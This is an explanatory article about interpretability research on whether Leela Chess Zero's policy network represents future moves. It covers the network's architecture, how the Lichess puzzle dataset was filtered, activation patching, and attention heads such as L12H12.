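# Which chess positions reveal future-move representations in Leela Chess Zero

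## What does Leela compute, and what would it mean for it to represent a future move?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and it is the strongest engine built around a deep neural network. It combines this network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, as well as the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The tree search is a conventional program that plays out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

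The network can also play without the search, choosing its move from a single pass over the position. It still finds combinations whose first move makes sense only because of a move two turns later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported that, in some positions, the network has learned to take its later moves into account when it chooses the current one. Their evidence comes from chess puzzles that they filtered to make look-ahead likely, and they did not claim that the network uses it in every position. How far the finding extends depends partly on what the network computes and partly on what counts as representing a future move.

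### The search, and a network trained on its results

Leela's search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions from the current one. For each move *a* in a position it stores three numbers: the probability *p*<sub>a</sub> that the network gave the move, the number of visits *n*<sub>a</sub> the move has received so far, and the average evaluation *q*<sub>a</sub> of the positions below it. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out, each round of the search starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the largest value of

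$$q_a + c\,\sqrt{n}\cdot\frac{p_a}{1+n_a}$$

where *n* is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and *c* grows slowly as visits accumulate. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term favours moves that the network rated highly and that the search has not visited much yet. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search passes the result back up the path, flipping its sign at each turn because a gain for one player is a loss for the other. In a match the engine plays the most visited move.

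The visit counts also serve as training data. In the standard scheme, the engine plays against itself, and training pushes the network's move probabilities towards each move's share of the visits. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it leads to mate and gives it 90% of the visits. The training target for that move is then 90%. The value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, is trained on the result of the game. The network in these studies was instead trained on searches guided by an earlier network, but Jenner and colleagues regard the objective as similar.

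So training rewards the network for choosing, in one forward pass, the move that a search would have found by trying continuations. This is only a reason to suspect that the network looks ahead, since a large enough set of rules of thumb might produce the same moves.

The researchers switch the search off because, with it running, the engine looks ahead as programmers wrote it to, and good play is no evidence of what the network has learned. They instead run the policy network, the part that produces the move probabilities, once per position. Even without search, a bot that uses only a Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which Jenner and colleagues place clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues put the network from the look-ahead studies on the same site and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending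 on the time control. The two sets of ratings are hard to compare because Sandmann and colleagues' bot played only other bots and drew its first five moves at random from the policy.

### Knight to g6

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle that White wins by force. Black's king is on h8, and White's queen covers g8, so the king can't escape there. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. That opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

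Chess players would call this a mate in two, because they count a turn by each side as one move. The papers count every turn separately, and the terms here follow them:

- The **first move** is knight to g6, the one the network must choose now.
- The **second move** is pawn takes g6, the opponent's reply.
- The **third move** is rook to h4, the player's follow-up.

The whole sequence, with best play by both sides, is called the principal variation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the same numbering to the fifth and seventh moves. A move's target square is the square where the piece lands. Here the first and second moves have the same target square, g6, because Black captures the piece that White has just moved there. The third move's target square is h4.

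From the starting position, the network has to output only the first move, not a follow-up. If a researcher plays the first two moves and feeds in the resulting position, the network chooses the rook move, but that is a separate computation. A future-move representation here would be information about rook to h4 inside the network while its input is still the starting position, before the knight has reached g6 or the pawn has moved.

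### From 64 squares to a move

The network is called T82-768x15x24h. It is a transformer, like today's language models, but it has one vector of numbers for each of the 64 squares instead of one for each piece of text. As the name indicates, each vector has 768 entries and passes through 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, as does Cruz. Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for what they describe as the same network, and nobody explains the difference. It was the strongest network that the Leela team officially supported when Jenner's project began. The team now uses a larger network called BT4 when its engine, Lc0, competes.

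Each square's input vector records which piece, if any, stands there, along with facts about the whole position, such as castling rights. It also marks every square that some piece could reach from there in one move. The network therefore does not have to learn that a rook can go from d4 to h4 on an open rank.

Each layer then updates all 64 vectors. Attention heads copy information between squares, and a small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. A square's vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called its residual stream. Any square can receive information from any other, whereas in most language models a word can draw only on the words before it. Leela also has an unusual component called smolgen, which adjusts the strength of attention between two squares based on the whole board position.

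The Leela team chose this design because its earlier networks, according to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), struggled with ideas involving squares far apart. Those networks were convolutional, so each square exchanged information only with its neighbours at each step, whereas an attention head can link any two squares in a single step. This also helps interpretability research, because each link is a number that a researcher can look up or set to zero. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these numbers, which makes about 1.5 million across the network.

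Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so the 15 layers are layers 0 to 14. The head that features most in these studies, L12H12, is head 12 in layer 12, which is the thirteenth layer. In Sandmann and colleagues' work, layer 13 is the second-to-last layer, and they call the output after layer 14 the final or full model.

After the last layer, the policy head turns the 64 vectors into scores for moves. It processes each square's vector in two ways, once as a possible source (a square that a piece leaves) and once as a possible target. Write *h*<sub>i</sub> for the final vector on square *i*, and *f* and *g* for the source and target versions of this processing. The score of a move from square *i* to square *j* is the dot product

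$$\text{score}(i \to j) = f(h_i)\cdot g(h_j)$$

The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to one. Pawn promotions require extra computation that isn't relevant to the experiments.

In the example, the score of the first move depends only on the final vectors for the knight's starting square and g6. For the mate on h4 to raise that score, an earlier layer must move information from h4 to one of those two squares, which only attention can do.

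The score of a current move depends only on its source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about a future move on that move's source and target squares. The architecture does not force this, and the information could in principle be anywhere in the network. The guess held up for target squares such as h4, whose vectors mattered far more for the output than those on most other squares.

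The original network takes as input the last eight positions of the game, including the current one. This complicates the many experiments that compare a puzzle with a slightly altered copy, such as one with a pawn removed, because the altered copy has no real game history. Jenner and colleagues tried blank histories, repeated positions and invented ones. Usually the output hardly changed, but sometimes it changed a lot for no clear reason. They therefore finetuned the network to behave the same with or without a history, and the finetuned network was as strong as the original. Their evidence that finetuning also preserved the internal mechanisms is anecdotal. Some attention heads they had already interpreted still seemed to have the same function. Cruz uses this finetuned version. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original and recovered each puzzle's history from the game it came from,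 so the papers' results come from two closely related networks.

### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

In this debate, a heuristic is a rule that favours a move because of how the current position looks, without any representation of what comes afterwards. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to favour for its geometry alone. In the comments under Jenner's post about the paper (2024), which shares its title, a reader described a more elaborate heuristic that would solve the example position: knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file.

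Look-ahead means using information about possible later moves to choose the current one. Jenner gave a similar working definition in an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, saying that the network represents moves it is likely to make a little later and uses that to decide what to play now. Showing that the network represents these moves requires different evidence from showing that it uses them.

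In one sense, the network represents a future move if its internal vectors contain information about that move. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the third move from those vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. The opponent's replies are a likely example. Cruz found that probes could partly recover them, but interventions gave no conclusive evidence that the network's output relied on them.

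The other claim is that the output depends on the information. To test that, researchers change something inside the network, such as the vector on h4, and measure how far the probability of the correct first move falls. A large fall shows that the network was using whatever was stored there, but not what that was. The h4 vector might matter for some reason other than the coming rook move. Jenner made the same point to Filan, saying that the probe is clearly about future moves but provides only correlational evidence, and that the causal evidence from interventions needs some interpretation before it supports look-ahead. The case for look-ahead needs both kinds of result to point to the same squares.

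Even together, they do not let Jenner and colleagues determine which algorithm the network uses. It might start from an attractive mate on h4 and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might take several candidate first moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up.

Search requires more than look-ahead, because the network must compare several possible lines before choosing a move. (Search here means search inside the network, not the tree search that the studies switch off.) Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without searching, by following a single promising line and falling back on some safe-looking move if that line fails. The 2024 experiments all concern positions with one clearly best line, so they do not test for search, although Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes searches. Cruz later argued from other puzzles that the network does consider more than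 one line.

The network's output can depend on look-ahead without look-ahead determining which move it ranks first. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the network represents the winning continuation and gives the right first move some probability because of it, but gives a different move a higher probability.

Concerns about AI safety partly motivated this work. Many researchers in that field worry about systems that plan internally and want methods to detect such planning. If a network plans on some inputs and uses heuristics on the rest, a test on the wrong inputs will miss the planning, and a test on carefully chosen inputs gives little idea of how common it is.

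## How were the test positions selected?

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500. Some of their selection conditions make it more likely that Leela has to look ahead to find the right move. Others mainly make look-ahead measurable, since researchers need to know which future move to look for inside the network. A position they excluded only because look-ahead would be hard to measure there may therefore involve as much of it as any they kept.

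### Where the puzzles come from

Lichess makes its puzzles automatically from games people have played. It went through about 300 million analysed games and re-analysed the interesting positions with Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, which searched up to 40 million positions for each one. This took more than 50 years of processor time. Software then tagged each puzzle by theme. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by treating every attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle, so puzzles that strong players fail to solve get high ratings.

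A typical entry starts with a blunder. In one, Black's bishop takes a rook on g3, and White has to find the refutation, a line of five moves, three of them White's. White's rook takes an undefended rook on e7, Black's queen gives check on b1, White blocks with a knight on c1, Black's queen takes the knight, and White's queen recaptures.

In every puzzle, the player to move has an advantage and only one move keeps it. This rules out most positions in a chess game, where players often have several reasonable moves and no forced win. Cruz later counted 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database. If that count and the 300 million games date from about the same time, Lichess found roughly one puzzle for every 74 games, and each game contains dozens of positions. Given Cruz's count, the 900,000 puzzles were probably a subset of the database, and Jenner and colleagues do not explain how they chose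 it.

### A known third move

Every puzzle in the dataset has a principal variation of at least three moves, mainly because the experiments look for traces of the third move. This condition also excludes puzzles that end after one move, such as an immediate checkmate. Most of the puzzles have two moves by the player, some have three, and very few have more. The dataset therefore provides the most evidence about looking two moves ahead and much less about anything deeper.

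The player must also have only one winning move at each turn. Jenner and colleagues did not have to filter for this, because Lichess guarantees it. Suppose White could win on the third move with either a rook or a queen. A researcher who found no trace of the rook move would not know whether Leela had represented the queen move instead or no future move at all. With only one winning move at each turn, researchers have a single right answer to train a probe on, and they know which first move should become less probable when an intervention disrupts look-ahead.

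### Puzzles that a small network fails

The condition that removes the most puzzles depends on a second, much weaker network called Little Demon 2. It is a convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than the main network. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation, because they wanted all of those moves to be hard to find. They did not apply this limit to the opponent's replies.

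This condition makes look-ahead likely. If such a small network finds a move, a fairly simple rule of thumb is probably enough to find it, so Leela's success on the same puzzle would be weak evidence of look-ahead. A very small network might well take the undefended rook on e7, but it is less likely to find a knight sacrifice that works only because of a later rook move.

Jenner and colleagues used the weak model rather than the Lichess difficulty ratings because the ratings reflect what people find hard, which may not be what neural networks find hard. Their method also works in domains without human ratings. They also used the weak model to help choose the corrupted positions for activation patching.

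However, the filter can't separate puzzles that require look-ahead from those that Little Demon 2 fails for other reasons. A puzzle may be beyond the heuristics of one small network but not those of a network 280 times larger, which has room for many more heuristics and subtler ones. Little Demon 2 is also convolutional, like the earlier Leela networks that struggled with distant squares, so it may have failed some puzzles because a bishop or rook acts from across the board, whether or not the solution depends on a future move.

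### Puzzles that Leela solves

Jenner and colleagues also discarded every puzzle in which Leela gave less than 50% probability to any of the player's correct moves, measured after the earlier moves had been played. In the remaining puzzles, Leela's top choice is therefore always the correct move. The condition excludes puzzles that Leela gets wrong, as well as those where the correct move is its top choice but has a probability of only 40%, for example.

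Jenner and colleagues changed their reason for this condition between two versions of the paper. In June 2024, they wrote that if Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line at all. In the NeurIPS version later that year, they dropped that claim and gave a methodological reason instead. They know which continuation to look for when Leela solves a puzzle, but when it fails, it may be representing any one of many incorrect lines.

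The later reason is the better one. Leela's failure to play a move doesn't show that it didn't represent the moves that would follow, as Sandmann and colleagues' results confirm. So the condition mostly helps with measurement. It probably also makes look-ahead a little more likely, since a network that puts more than half its probability on a surprising sacrifice has presumably detected something that justifies it.

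Together, the selection conditions leave the puzzles on which Leela clearly outperforms Little Demon 2, a smaller, weaker network. In the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' paper, Jenner argued that this is a useful way to choose inputs for interpretability research in general, because it filters out what the small network can already do and lets researchers concentrate on whatever makes the larger one better.

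### Replies that are easy to guess

Finally, Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles in which the weak model, Little Demon 2, gave the opponent's reply (the second move of the principal variation) less than 50% probability. In the remaining puzzles, the weak model fails to predict the player's moves but does predict the opponent's reply.

The purpose is again measurement. Jenner explained to Filan that if the opponent has two good replies, the player's follow-up depends on which one is played, so the researchers no longer know which third move to look for. Even a perfect probe could not reliably predict that move before the opponent has chosen a reply.

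Of all the conditions, this one may discard the most interesting positions. When the opponent has several serious replies, a player has to work out an answer to each to be sure of a move. Comparing several lines would help most in these positions, but the condition removes them because the experiments can't handle them. The remaining positions have forcing lines, in which each side has one clearly best move at each step.

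### Two accounts of the thresholds

Cruz reused the same dataset and described how it was made, but with different numbers.

| Condition | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| The weak model fails | At most 10% on each of the player's moves | Less than 5% on the first move |
| Leela succeeds | At least 50% on each of the player's moves | At least 50% on the first, second and third moves |
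| The reply is predictable | Weak model gives the second move at least 50% | Weak model gives the second move more than 70% |

Each account's rule accepts some puzzles that the other's rejects. If the weak model gives the first move a 7% probability, the puzzle fails Cruz's rule but could pass the paper's. If it gives the first move 3% and the third move 40%, the puzzle fails the paper's rule but could pass Cruz's.

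The paper's rule is stricter than Cruz's account of it. For the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 to be in the dataset, the weak model must assign even the rook checkmate a probability of no more than 10%. Under Cruz's account, the model only has to miss the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues kept their figures unchanged in the NeurIPS version, so any error in them remains there. Some evidence favours Cruz's figures of 5% and 70%. Cruz based the implementation heavily on the published code, and again described these thresholds as the original ones when building another dataset. Jenner has also informally given the weak model's limit as 5%.

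This should be easy to settle because the code and data are public. The paper's repository, HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp*, includes the script that generates the dataset, make_puzzles.py. Its setup instructions don't list the thresholds, but they link to the filtered puzzles, the unfiltered ones and the weak model. Anyone could run the weak model on the filtered puzzles and check the probability it gives each correct first move. Cruz's account is wrong if many of these probabilities lie between 5% and 10%, and the paper's is probably wrong if none do.

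The disagreement matters to anyone who rebuilds the dataset. Sandmann and colleagues applied the 2024 criteria and got 23,601 solved puzzles, about 5% more than the original 22,500. Different thresholds could explain the difference, but so could a newer copy of the Lichess database or their use of the original Leela network instead of the finetuned one. The disagreement does not affect the measurements that Jenner and colleagues or Cruz made on the original puzzles, because those puzzles are the same whichever description is right.

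### Whether the results shaped the filter

Jenner and colleagues write that they chose the filtering procedure and thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and checking that these seemed "intuitively 'interesting'". They also write that they did not tune the procedure on any interpretability results. Such tuning could have let them adjust the filter until the effect they hoped for appeared.

According to Jenner's post, the team began with tactical puzzles and got some promising results, but they were noisy and the effects were often small. Jenner thought that many of the puzzles were still easy to solve by pattern matching. The team then began discarding puzzles that a much weaker model could solve, which "made our results instantly cleaner", and effects that had appeared in some of the puzzles now appeared more reliably.

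Both statements can be true. The researchers may never have changed a threshold from, say, 15% to 10% because the effects looked better. But they adopted the weak-model condition after getting disappointing results without it, and they saw the results improve, so at least the decision to filter this way was influenced by what they found.

How much the selection matters depends on the claim. It matters little for showing that Leela sometimes represents future moves, because one set of positions where it does is enough. The filter also uses only the networks' outputs, never their internal activations. Sandmann and colleagues, whose datasets follow the same criteria, point out that they did not select for look-ahead mechanisms, so the selection did not produce any such mechanisms they find. The selection matters more for the average size of an effect. That average describes a population of puzzles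 that the researchers settled on partly because effects were clearer there, and there is no good reason to expect the same average in Lichess puzzles generally.

### An excess of sacrifices

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%, an effect that Jenner and colleagues did not intend. The squares usually match because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as with the knight on g6, but an ordinary exchange on one square would also count.

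The two percentages imply that a puzzle with a shared target square was more than five times as likely to end up in the dataset as one without. Of the original 900,000 puzzles, about 423,000 had a shared target square, and about 18,700 of those (4.4%) were kept. Of the other 477,000, only about 3,800 (0.8%) were kept.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be harder for the weak model, which makes sense because giving up a piece looks bad unless one sees what comes next. The condition on replies probably also favors sacrifices, though they don't mention it. Taking a piece that has just moved onto an attacked square is among the most natural moves in chess, and even a tiny network is likely to give it a high probability. A sacrifice thus tends to satisfy both conditions, because the weak model misses the first move but finds the reply. A quiet first move that leaves the opponent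 several sensible replies tends to fail the second condition.

This imbalance affects every average over the whole dataset because the effects are stronger in puzzles with a shared target square.

### What the 2.5% measures

The 22,500 surviving puzzles are 2.5% of the original 900,000. These are the puzzles that Leela solves, that the small network Little Demon 2 fails, and that have a predictable reply. None of these conditions tests whether Leela looks ahead, so the 2.5% doesn't measure how often it does. A somewhat stronger network in place of Little Demon 2 would have solved more of the puzzles, so fewer would have remained, even with no change in what Leela does.

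Look-ahead may also occur in many of the discarded puzzles. Jenner told Filan that his best guess is that it always happens to some extent, because it is probably hard for a neural network to switch a circuit off completely in some positions. In an easy puzzle, heuristics may be enough to find the right move, so removing the look-ahead would not change the answer. Other puzzles were discarded because Leela failed them or because the opponent had a real choice of replies, and neither reason shows that look-ahead was absent. If Jenner's guess is right, the 2.5% figure greatly understates how often look-ahead occurs.

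The figure could also overestimate how often look-ahead matters to the move Leela chooses. Jenner told Filan that even after all the filtering, the interventions have no effect on some puzzles. The team looked at some of these by hand and thought many had a reasonable explanation, but Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

The 2.5% figure does not apply to whole games, because the 900,000 positions were already tactical puzzles with a single winning move. In the comments on the announcement post, Jenner cited the figure as a reason for caution in generalising the results, and added that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

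## Which squares and attention heads carry information about the third move?

In the filtered puzzles, Leela's choice of first move depends heavily on the vector for the third move's target square. Jenner and colleagues found this with activation patching, which replaces one internal vector with its value from a slightly altered position. They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often moves information from that square to the first move's target square.

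### Replacing one vector

In the example puzzle, White's knight goes to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The altered copy, called the corrupted position, differs only on h6. That square must be empty in the original because the rook checks the king on h8 along the h-file, so the change is presumably an extra pawn. The pawn would block the check, so the knight sacrifice would no longer lead to mate on h4.

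Patching then takes three passes through the network:

1. Run the original position and record the probability of knight to g6.
2. Run the corrupted position and save every square's vector after every layer.
3. Run the original again, but after one chosen layer overwrite one square's vector with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new probability.

Suppose the third pass replaces the h4 vector after layer 10 with the one from the board with a pawn on h6, and leaves every other square's vector as it was with h6 empty. If knight to g6 becomes much less likely, the original h4 vector must have contained information that Leela needed and that the pawn changed. The contents of h4 are the same in both positions, so the difference must have come from other squares through attention.

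Covering all 64 squares and all 15 layers takes 960 such interventions per puzzle. The measure is the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where *p* is its probability before patching and *p′* its probability afterwards:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two positions, so a small effect doesn't show that a square is unimportant. For example, the mate depends on White's queen covering g8, but the queen covers g8 with or without a pawn on h6, so patching the queen's square might have very little effect.

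### A second selection

The choice of corrupted position largely determines what patching can find. According to the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' paper, the team first took replacement vectors from other randomly chosen puzzles, which made many parts of the network seem important. Small manual changes to the position worked much better, as long as they changed the best move in a non-obvious way. The team automated this with the same weak model it had used to filter the puzzles.

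For each puzzle, a program makes one change at a time. It adds a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves some other piece to an empty square. After discarding illegal positions, it typically has a few hundred candidates, to which it applies three tests:

- Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%. If that move is still good, there is no reason to expect patching to have any effect.
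- The weak model's log odds for the move may fall by no more than 0.2. This removes changes that spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands.
- The position must not become much better for the player. Leela's probability of winning minus its probability of losing may rise by no more than 0.1. Otherwise the program might put Black's queen where White can take it, and knight to g6 would become less likely only because taking the queen is better.

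The program picks the passing candidate that changes the weak model's move probabilities least, according to Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The gap between the two models is large. Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the corrupted one, a fall of more than 2.2 in log odds. The weak model gives it at most 10% in the original position, and a fall of 0.2 in log odds would reduce 10% to about 8%.

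This adds a second selection after the puzzle filters, since the program keeps only changes that affect Leela substantially and the weak model very little. Jenner and colleagues reason that look-ahead should be sensitive to such changes, while shallow heuristics should be mostly unaffected. The pawn on h6 fits this reasoning well, since it prevents neither the knight's move nor the capture on g6 and matters because of the rook's move two turns later. But, as with the puzzle filters, the weak model may be too small to respond even to a change that has nothing to do with a later move.

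The selection guarantees a large difference in output between the positions in each pair. It does not determine where in the network patching will locate that difference, so the location is a real result. The average effect size is less general because it depends on the rule for choosing corruptions. Jenner and colleagues call their numerical cutoffs somewhat arbitrary and say they did not tune them on interpretability results.

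### How much the third move's square matters

Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average over the whole dataset. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that square, the first move's target square and the corrupted square. These largest effects averaged 0.55.

This comparison is demanding because the 0.55 comes from whichever of the 61 squares mattered most in each puzzle, whereas the researchers chose the third move's square in advance from the solution. If patching damaged the network equally wherever they applied it, the largest effect among the 61 squares should have been at least as large as the effect on the third move's square.

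How much a given fall in log odds lowers a move's probability depends on where that probability starts. A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%.

| Fall in log odds | Odds divided by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 6.6 | 13% | 58% |

The filters removed every puzzle in which Leela gave the correct move a probability below 50%, so the 50% column shows the lowest possible starting point. An average fall of 1.88 therefore doesn't imply that Leela's top move usually changes. In puzzles where the correct move started with a very high probability, it could still rank first after a fall of that size.

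The effect of patching the same square also varies widely between puzzles. Jenner and colleagues give the average as 1.88 ± 0.04, where 0.04 is two standard errors. With about 22,500 puzzles, that implies a standard deviation of about 3, which is larger than the average. Some puzzles show no effect at all, while in others, Jenner told Filan, a probability of 50% or 60% falls to around 10%.

So 1.88 is a poor guide to any single position, despite its narrow error margin. Jenner and colleagues also warn that unknown systematic errors might be much larger than the statistical ones.

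### From h6 to h4 to g6

The most important square changes from layer to layer. In the example, it is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The averages over the whole dataset follow the same order, from the corrupted square to the third move's target and then the first move's target.

The beginning and end of this sequence follow from how the network is built. The two inputs differ only on the corrupted square, so at first all the relevant information is there. At the end, the policy head scores knight to g6 using only the final vectors of g6 and the square the knight leaves. A network that relied entirely on heuristics would show the same beginning and end.

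The architecture doesn't require h4 to matter in between, but its effect is large around layers 10 and 11. After layer 12, the first move's square matters most. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own sets of puzzles and also found that the third move's square loses importance after layer 11. These results suggest that information about the blocked file reaches h4 and then passes to g6. Patching squares one at a time can't establish that route, though, because it measures how important each square is at each layer, not where its information goes next.

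When Cruz repeated the patching, the effect of the remaining squares often rose sharply at the last layer. This rise usually came from the target square of the move that Leela preferred in the corrupted position. Patching in that square's final vector probably raises that move's score, which lowers the probability of the correct move. The late rise is therefore unrelated to look-ahead.

The second move, the opponent's reply, has no comparable effect. This is hard to see in the example because the first and second moves both land on g6. But Jenner and colleagues separately examined puzzles where the two squares differ, and the second move's square still did not stand out. Cruz found the same for the second move, and for the fourth move in longer lines.

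Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, and suggest two explanations. The first is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, because the filters kept only those where even the weak model predicts it. The second is that removing information about the best reply may not make Leela rate its own first move any lower. For example, if Leela no longer took into account that the pawn can capture on g6, it would have no reason to rate a knight move to that square lower. In that case, Leela might represent and use the reply without this measurement detecting it, because the measurement only registers interventions that make the correct move less likely.

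The squares that pieces leave also matter surprisingly little. The rook must start from d4 or another suitable square to reach h4, yet h4 is the square that stands out. Cruz checked this in puzzles where the first two moves share a target square, grouping them by how the starting squares overlap with the others. The starting squares had no significant effect in any group, and the results for the target squares hardly changed. Jenner and colleagues don't know why target squares seem to matter more than starting squares in Leela.

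Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments with the value head, measuring the log odds of Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of move probabilities, and found broadly the same pattern. This is expected if the mechanism is in the layers that the policy and value heads share.

### What could be stored on h4

Patching doesn't show whether the h4 vector represents the move rook to h4 or a more ordinary fact, such as whether a piece on h4 would have a clear line to the king. In the comments on Jenner and colleagues' announcement post, the reader who proposed a heuristic for this puzzle objected that a network that had only memorised the pattern would also need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so disrupting the h4 vector would hurt its performance too.

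Jenner told Filan that heuristic importance alone is unlikely to explain why these squares matter, since patching them has a larger average effect than patching the most important of the other squares in each position. This is a good reply to the idea that h4 is just a generally important square, but a weaker one to the reader's objection that the network may have memorised a pattern for this sacrifice, because such a pattern would give h4 a special role for the same reason that look-ahead would.

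The experiment also tests only whether the information is necessary. Putting the corrupted h4 vector into the original position can show that Leela does worse without the original vector. Testing whether the original h4 vector is enough by itself to make Leela favour the sacrifice would require putting it into the corrupted position.

A puzzle where patching has no effect is also ambiguous. Leela may not be looking ahead in it, or the chosen corruption may spoil the first move in a way that doesn't involve the third. The information may also be in several places, so that replacing one copy changes little. Cruz notes that patching can miss effects spread over several components. The share of puzzles with a clear effect is therefore not an estimate of how often Leela looks ahead.

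These interventions all make Leela less likely to find the right move. Jenner told Filan that it would be nice to have an experiment that made the network choose a different move by adding the right information, but that the team had no such result. Such a result would be more convincing, because far more interventions would make a network play worse than would make it prepare a particular different follow-up.

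### L12H12

Any information that passes from h4 to g6 must go through an attention head. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn, and patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other. It lowered the value head's log odds of winning by 0.49, which they describe as just as important as its effect on the policy. L14H3 also seemed very important when they measured effects on the value head. L12H12's effect of about 0.5 is much smaller than the 1.88 for patching the third move's square, so that square probably also influences the output through other routes.

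The attention head L12H12 has 4,096 entries, each setting how much one square receives from another. In 29.8% of the dataset's puzzles, the largest entry is the one that sets how much the first move's target square receives from the third move's target square (in the example, how much g6 receives from h4). If the largest entry fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

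Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The phrase refers to the order of the moves in the game, and the information still goes forward through the network's layers.

A large attention entry may not affect the network's output, so Jenner and colleagues tested this one by setting it to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner told Filan that removing an entire random other head also has very little effect.

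The large effect of this one number, out of about 1.5 million, is strong evidence that L12H12 links the two squares, because a generic disturbance should do more damage when it affects 4,095 entries instead of one. The timing also agrees with the patching results. L12H12 reads the h4 vector as it stands after layer 11, so it cannot pass on a change made to h4 after layer 12, which is about where h4 stops mattering and g6 starts to matter.

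However, this result holds for only a minority of puzzles, though more than 10% of the dataset is at least 2,250 positions, which is plenty to show that the mechanism exists. In most of the others, removing the attention entry has an effect of less than 1.5, which isn't surprising given that the entry is the largest in only 29.8% of puzzles. The effect also depends on the type of puzzle, and it is much weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

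In those puzzles, Jenner and colleagues also tested whether L12H12 instead sends information to the second move's target square, which is usually the same as the first move's. Cutting the link from the third move's target to the second's had an even smaller effect than cutting the link to the first's. So the first move's target is probably the relevant destination, as one would expect if the information helps to choose that move.

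### Heads that follow a piece's moves

Other heads seem to help work out what would happen after the third move. Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In a knight head, for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away, whether or not it has a knight on it. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. Together they make up more than a fifth of all the heads.

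They left out kings, pawns and queens for practical reasons. Their dataset contains few puzzles that start with a king move. Pawns capture differently from how they advance, and separate heads seem to handle the two kinds of move. There are at most a few queen heads, perhaps because Leela handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

The hypothesis is that if a rook is going to land on h4, Leela uses its rook heads to compute what a rook would do there. These heads connect h4 with the rest of the h-file, including h8, where the king is. To test this, the researchers took only the heads that match the piece making the third move and cut all attention from that move's target square to other squares, except the square the piece comes from. In the example, they would cut every link from h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4, so that Leela could still consider the move rook to h4 but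 not its consequences.

The example only illustrates the method, because its line ends in checkmate on the third move. Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles whose solution continues after the third move, so that the move would still have consequences to work out. Most puzzles in the dataset have just two moves by the player, so the test covers a minority of them, but at least several thousand.

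In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5. The L12H12 experiment produced a similar fall in just over 10% of puzzles, but it removed only one number and covered the whole dataset. This experiment covered only the longer lines and removed far more numbers throughout the network, about 1,800 when the piece is a rook (63 in each of 29 heads). The piece-movement heads therefore aren't necessarily six times as important as L12H12.

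The controls matter more than the size of the effect because they show that the effect depends on which piece will move to the square, even though that piece is still elsewhere on the board. Making the same kind of cut at a random square had little impact, as did cutting attention from the third move's square in the heads for other pieces. If h4 mattered only as a square, cutting in the rook heads should not have such a different effect from cutting in the knight heads.

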